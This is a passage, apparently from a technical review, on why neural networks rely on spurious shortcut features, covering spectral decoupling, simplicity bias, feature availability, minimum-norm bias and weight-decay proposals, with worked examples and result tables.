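ln(1 + e^(−m)) + ½κm²

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.6, and pushing the margin any higher makes the loss rise.

Suppose the sky agrees with the label on 90 of 100 images and the shape agrees on all of them. Partway through training, the sky contributes 1.5 to the logit and the shape contributes 0.5. The margin is 2 on the 90 images where the sky agrees with the label and −1 on the other 10. The table shows how much gradient descent pushes each contribution on average.

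| | Push on sky | Push on shape |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | +0.034 | +0.180 |
| With the penalty | −0.156 | +0.010 |

The penalty reverses the direction in which training pushes the sky feature. Training then converges only when the whole margin of 1.6 comes from the shape feature and none from the sky.

In a version of Colored MNIST, colour agreed with the label on 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Wrong labels on a quarter of the images limited the best possible accuracy to 75%. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy, training with the spectral decoupling penalty reached 68.4%, and training on greyscale images reached 73.0%. The penalised network had still learned colour. Given colour without a digit, both it and the ordinary network scored 9.4%, far below chance, because colour usually indicated the wrong class in the test set. The penalised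 network was less confident about colour, so the shape of a digit could outweigh it.

On CelebA, a variant of the penalty raised accuracy on the rarest group, blond men, from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The results on CelebA and Colored MNIST both depended on careful tuning. The CelebA variant had four settings to adjust, and the researchers tuned the penalty for Colored MNIST using the test conditions.

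### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to prefer simple features even when complex ones predict the label just as well. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which a single threshold on one feature separated the classes, while other features divided them into five alternating bands. They trained networks on these datasets, then randomised one kind of feature at a time. Randomising the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while randomising all the complex features had no effect. Adding more of the complex features didn't reduce this reliance on the simple one. The results held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and with several optimisers.

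Gradient flow alone can bias a network towards simple solutions. Lyu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* that gradient flow leads a two-layer network to a linear classifier when the data are symmetric and linearly separable. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) extended the theory to general datasets in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, for networks that start from very small weights.

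While the weights are small, the hidden units barely affect one another. A unit whose incoming weights point in direction v grows exponentially, at a rate given by the size of

G(v) = (1/n) Σ ½φ(v, xᵢ)yᵢ

where φ is the unit's output, yᵢ is the label (1 or −1) and n is the number of training examples. G is large when the unit's output closely follows the label. Units that line up with the best directions soon dwarf the rest. Suppose two units start at 10⁻⁶ and grow at rates of 0.5 and 0.4. When the first reaches 0.1, the second is at 0.01. If both start at 10⁻¹², the second has reached only about 0.0006 by then, so smaller starting weights strengthen the bias.

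The number of these dominant directions depends on the data, not the network's width, so a network with thousands of units can behave like one with only a few. For one family of datasets, Tsoy and Konstantinov also show that the network eventually retains only the features it learned first. This result assumes that a four-unit network converges in a particular way, an assumption they support with simulations and partial proofs.

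Researchers tested the idea on images by training a ResNet-18 on a version of MNIST-CIFAR in which the digit always matched the class of the photograph. They then froze the network and trained a new linear classifier on its last hidden representation to recognise the photograph when the two no longer matched. The classifier's accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on photographs alone. With a mild penalty on the classifier's weights, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. Without the penalty it did not fall, but the classifier needed much larger weights. The representation apparently still contained information about the photograph, in a part that had become small relative to the rest.

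Norm growth therefore has a causal role here, but only relative growth matters. The simple feature's weights grow faster than the others early in training, and the network remains dependent on that feature even if its weights stop growing. These proofs do not show that larger steps would remove the bias.

### Feature availability

A network can also rely on a feature because it is prominent in the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract and use it (its availability). They built datasets that varied the two separately and found that deep nonlinear networks relied on available features more than the statistically best classifier would, sometimes at the expense of more predictive ones.

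*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) connects a feature's availability to the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output for another. Networks learn patterns with larger kernel eigenvalues faster. In linear networks, features shared by large clusters of training examples have large eigenvalues, so these networks learn them first.

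These features also keep more influence after training. If the cluster centres are perpendicular to one another, the best linear fit under squared error gives the feature of a cluster a weight of size

w = πμ/(s² + πμ²)

Here π is the cluster's share of the training data, μ is the distance of its centre from the origin, and s² is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with 90% and 10% of the data and μ = 1. Their weights are nearly equal when s² is 0.01 (0.99 and 0.91), but differ widely when s² is 1 (0.47 and 0.09). The learning rate does not appear in the formula, because every run that reaches the best fit has these weights.

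The formula also implies that a feature's size and the network's reliance on it are only loosely connected. With s² at 1, making the larger cluster's feature ten times as strong reduces its weight from 0.47 to 0.10. Its contribution to the output at the cluster's centre, wμ, only doubles, from 0.47 to 0.99, and can never exceed 1. A strong signal makes a feature available, but strengthening it beyond some point adds almost nothing to the network's reliance on it.

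Lim and colleagues found higher availability for shortcut labels than for true labels in a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds and CelebA. This evidence is weakened because they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions. Their controlled test is more convincing because they changed the feature directly, and a patch in the corner of handwritten digits became more available when they enlarged it from one pixel to 7 × 7.

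### How small norms can favour a shortcut

Cross-entropy keeps a linear classifier's weights growing, but their direction converges to that of the max-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Training can therefore increase the parameter norm indefinitely and still favour solutions that need little norm.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that this preference can favour a shortcut over a feature that is always right. Suppose the sky has a value of 10 or −10 and agrees with the label on all but 10 training images. The shape has a value of 1 or −1 and is always correct. Each image also has 1,000 random values of typical size 1. The classifier has two simple ways to fit the data:

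- **Use the shape.** This takes a weight of 1, so the squared norm is 1.
- **Use the sky and memorise the exceptions.** A weight of 0.1 on the sky gives the ordinary images a margin of 1 and the exceptions a margin of −1. Lifting each exception by 2 through its own random values adds only about 2²/1,000, or 0.004, to the squared norm. The total is 0.1² + 10 × 0.004 = 0.05.

The second total is actually somewhat higher, because memorising the exceptions slightly disturbs the other images, but it stays well below 1. The network relies on the shortcut because the shortcut feature is large, so it needs only a small weight.

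In a simulation by Puli and colleagues, a linear classifier with 300 inputs and 1,000 training examples reached 100% training accuracy. Even after 50,000 passes through the data, its accuracy was below 40% when the shortcut's relationship with the label was reversed. The classifier had fewer weights than training examples, so this kind of shortcut learning does not require an oversized model.

Larger models can rely more on spurious features. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) considers the case where the core features are noisy. A network that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the images that contradict it, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise every image in which that feature is unclear. With 1,000 images, the first network might memorise 10 and the second 160. The squared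 norm of the weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of memorised images, so the network that uses the spurious feature again has the smallest weights.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNets of different widths on CelebA, giving the rare groups extra weight in the loss. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst-performing group, while networks wide enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60%. Discarding most of the common images reduces the advantage of memorising the exceptions, and a wide network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data misclassified 15.1% of the worst-performing group.

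These results reverse the feature-norm argument, since a preference for small norms leads to the shortcut. They also suggest a way to repair it. If the hidden response to sky is already large, the readout needs only a small weight to use it, just as the classifier above needed only 0.1. A growing feature norm could therefore reduce the weight the readout needs to use the sky. This would work best if the representation stayed nearly fixed while the readout learned, because when all the layers train together, the weights that produce the large response also count towards the norm. No experiment has tested the link between feature-norm growth and reliance on the shortcut at different learning rates.

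### Does controlling the margins help?

Puli and colleagues argue that a network relying on a shortcut such as sky has large margins on images where the sky predicts the correct label and small margins on the rest, while a network using a perfect core feature can have the same margin on every image. They therefore designed losses that rise again once a margin becomes too large. Spectral decoupling is one of the four losses they tested, and they think it works by making the margins more uniform. They also note that an assumption behind Pezeshki and colleagues' explanation fails in the simple linear task, even though spectral decoupling works there.

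The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group, averaged over two runs. CivilComments is a set of online comments in which mentions of particular demographic groups are a shortcut for predicting toxicity.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | The four margin-control losses |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4% to 82.8% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9% to 80.5% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8% to 69.9% |

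On CelebA, the results of ordinary training also varied by more than 20 percentage points across combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values make training unstable and stop the margins from growing. This nearly contradicts Barsbey and colleagues' explanation, in which large learning rates help by making logits grow quickly and mistakes more confident. Both explanations could hold at different stages of training, but Puli and colleagues changed learning rate and weight decay together in the runs they compared, so their comparison doesn't establish which one controlled the margins.

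Lim and colleagues argue that large margins cannot be the only cause of shortcut reliance. They prove that as the logit penalty becomes very strong, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one that squared error would give, and they derive a formula showing that squared error also favours shortcuts. They disagree with Puli and colleagues partly because the two theories assume different data. Puli and colleagues assume that the core feature has no noise, so equal margins are possible and only the core feature provides them. The examples in Lim and colleagues' theory scatter around their cluster centres, so no linear classifier can give them all the same margin.

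### A shortcut to the XOR problem

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved how a shortcut can dominate a nonlinear network trained on random batches. Each input is a list of d entries, each either 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries are equal (the XOR problem), and neither entry alone predicts it. The third entry is the shortcut, which matches the label on all but a small fraction q of the examples. The remaining entries are noise.

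A two-layer ReLU network trains on a fresh batch at every step. With learning rate η, training goes through three phases:

1. **Alignment** takes about √(log d / d)/η steps. In each hidden unit, the weight on the shortcut comes to have the same sign as the unit's readout weight.
2. **Rapid growth** takes about log(log d)/η steps. The shortcut weights grow exponentially, and soon the network's predictions follow the shortcut alone. The XOR weights also grow, but from a much smaller start.
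3. **Suppression** takes up most of the remaining training. The shortcut weights grow more slowly as the network becomes confident, and the XOR weights receive exponentially less gradient.

By the end, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on the rest. This takes about as long as a similar network would need to learn XOR without a shortcut. This account is the closest of these to the feature-norm argument, because growth in the response to a spurious feature directly suppresses the core feature. However, the growth doesn't depend on an absence of oscillation, and it increases the shortcut's contribution to the output as well as the hidden response.

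The proof has narrow conditions. It requires a small learning rate and large batches, so it says little about the effect of large steps. It also requires q to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. For a fixed q, the shortcut weight w changes at each step by approximately

ηw(1 − q − ψ)

where ψ is the probability that the network gives to the class the shortcut indicates. As in the earlier shortcut example, growth stops when ψ matches the shortcut's actual success rate, 1 − q, even under gradient flow.

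The network can then learn XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar derive when the XOR weight overtakes the shortcut weight in a simplified gradient-flow model of one hidden unit. The table shows the times their formula gives for an XOR weight that starts at 0.001 just as the shortcut weight reaches its balance point.

| Share of examples that contradict the shortcut | Shortcut weight at balance | Time until the XOR weight overtakes it |
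|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 18 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 2.6 | 571 |

The formula is only a rough guide. In one of the full simulations, the shortcut still dominated the plotted run even though 10% of the examples contradicted it. With more contradicting examples, several units learned XOR at around step 500, and the shortcut weights rose and then fell.

LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the weights fall because they overshoot the balance point. But the weights can also fall without overshooting, because learning a perfect core feature lowers the best logit for the shortcut, as in the earlier sky example.

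### Shortcuts that remain after the core feature is learned

Networks keep the spurious feature even after learning the core one. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) varied both the complexity of a spurious feature and how often it matched the label. Simpler or more reliable spurious features slowed down learning of the core feature. The network used separate groups of units for the two features, and it kept the spurious group after it had fully learned the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same separation in their XOR simulations.

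This makes feature norms harder to interpret. If a network keeps its sky units, a block of sky blue can still produce a large hidden response after the network has learned to recognise birds and planes by shape. Rosenfeld and Risteski saw feature norms decline slowly without vanishing, which is compatible with this.

Having separate units for core and spurious features also helps to explain why retraining only the readout can remove a network's reliance on a spurious correlation. The new readout can give the core units more weight and the spurious ones less. The network then relies less on the spurious feature, even though each image's last hidden representation, and therefore its feature norm, stays the same. This is strong evidence that a large feature norm is not enough to cause over-reliance.

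Some methods for correcting shortcuts train a network briefly and assume that the examples it gets wrong are the ones that contradict the shortcut. Qiu, Kuang and Goel found that networks don't always learn the shortcut and the core feature in separate phases, so these methods may select the wrong examples.

### Features unrelated to the label

A network may even learn features that carry no information about the label. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) identified this effect in a theoretical study of two-layer ReLU networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. The networks learned uncorrelated features alongside predictive ones, and then failed when the data changed.

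Suppose half of all plane photographs and half of all bird photographs contain clouds. In a linear network that does not yet favour either class, the planes with clouds push the cloud weight up and the birds with clouds push it down equally, so it stays near zero. Now take a ReLU unit that responds to planes and outputs zero for birds. Birds do not affect its incoming weights, because the gradient is zero wherever the unit is inactive. Only the planes affect its cloud weight, and they all push it in the same direction. The unit becomes a detector of planes with clouds, and may respond weakly to a plane in a clear sky.

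Here the response to clouds grows as a by-product of learning to recognise planes. Rosenfeld and Risteski assume that training amplifies useful signals and shrinks noise unrelated to the label, but in a nonlinear network the response to a feature may grow even if the feature was never useful. Clouds also need not produce opposing signals in such a unit, since the images whose gradients would oppose this growth don't activate it.

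Zhang and colleagues also trained networks to copy the internal representations of another network that performed well when the data changed. These networks still failed to generalise, so training them directly on good features was not enough to prevent the problem.

### The norm-hierarchy proposal

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose that networks first find shortcut solutions with large parameter norms, and that weight decay then slowly moves them to solutions with smaller norms and better features. The time this takes should be roughly

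T = ln(V₁/V₂)/(ηκ)

where V₁ and V₂ are the squared parameter norms of the two solutions, η is the learning rate and κ is the strength of weight decay. If V₁ is ten times V₂ and κ is 0.001, the change takes about 23,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and 4.6 million at 0.0005. The training time is about 2,300 in both cases, so a smaller learning rate would delay the change only when researchers compare runs by number of steps.

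In this account, a large norm indicates that a network still uses the shortcut, and shrinking the norm corrects this. That conflicts with the minimum-norm results, where the shortcut has the smaller norm. The proposal is also inconsistent, because shortcut solutions have the larger norm in its formal definition but the smaller norm in its argument for why training reaches them first.

The experiments offer little support for the proposal. Truong and Truong added coloured borders to CIFAR-10 images so that the colour usually matched the class, then tested small convolutional networks on images without borders. Accuracy was highest with weak weight decay, at 58% to 69%. It was 55% to 58% at intermediate strengths, where the proposal predicts that networks move to better features. The predicted relationship between weight decay and delay did not appear either. ResNet-18s did perform best at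 an intermediate strength, but Truong and Truong tried only three.

On natural photographs, stronger weight decay did not reduce reliance on shortcuts. As weight decay increased, accuracy on the worst-performing group stayed between 7.2% and 9.3% in Waterbirds and fell slightly, from 89.1% to 87.0%, on a CelebA task. Truong and Truong attribute these results to shortcut and core solutions whose norms are not clearly separated. They report much better agreement on modular arithmetic, but leave the details to other work.

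One of their comparisons is more informative about norms in general. They trained two ResNet-18s that differed only in how they normalised signals between layers. One used batch normalisation, and the other used group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels within each image. The squared parameter norm fell from its peak by 66% in the first network and 67% in the second, but accuracy on images without borders was 78.1% in the first and 50.5% in the second.
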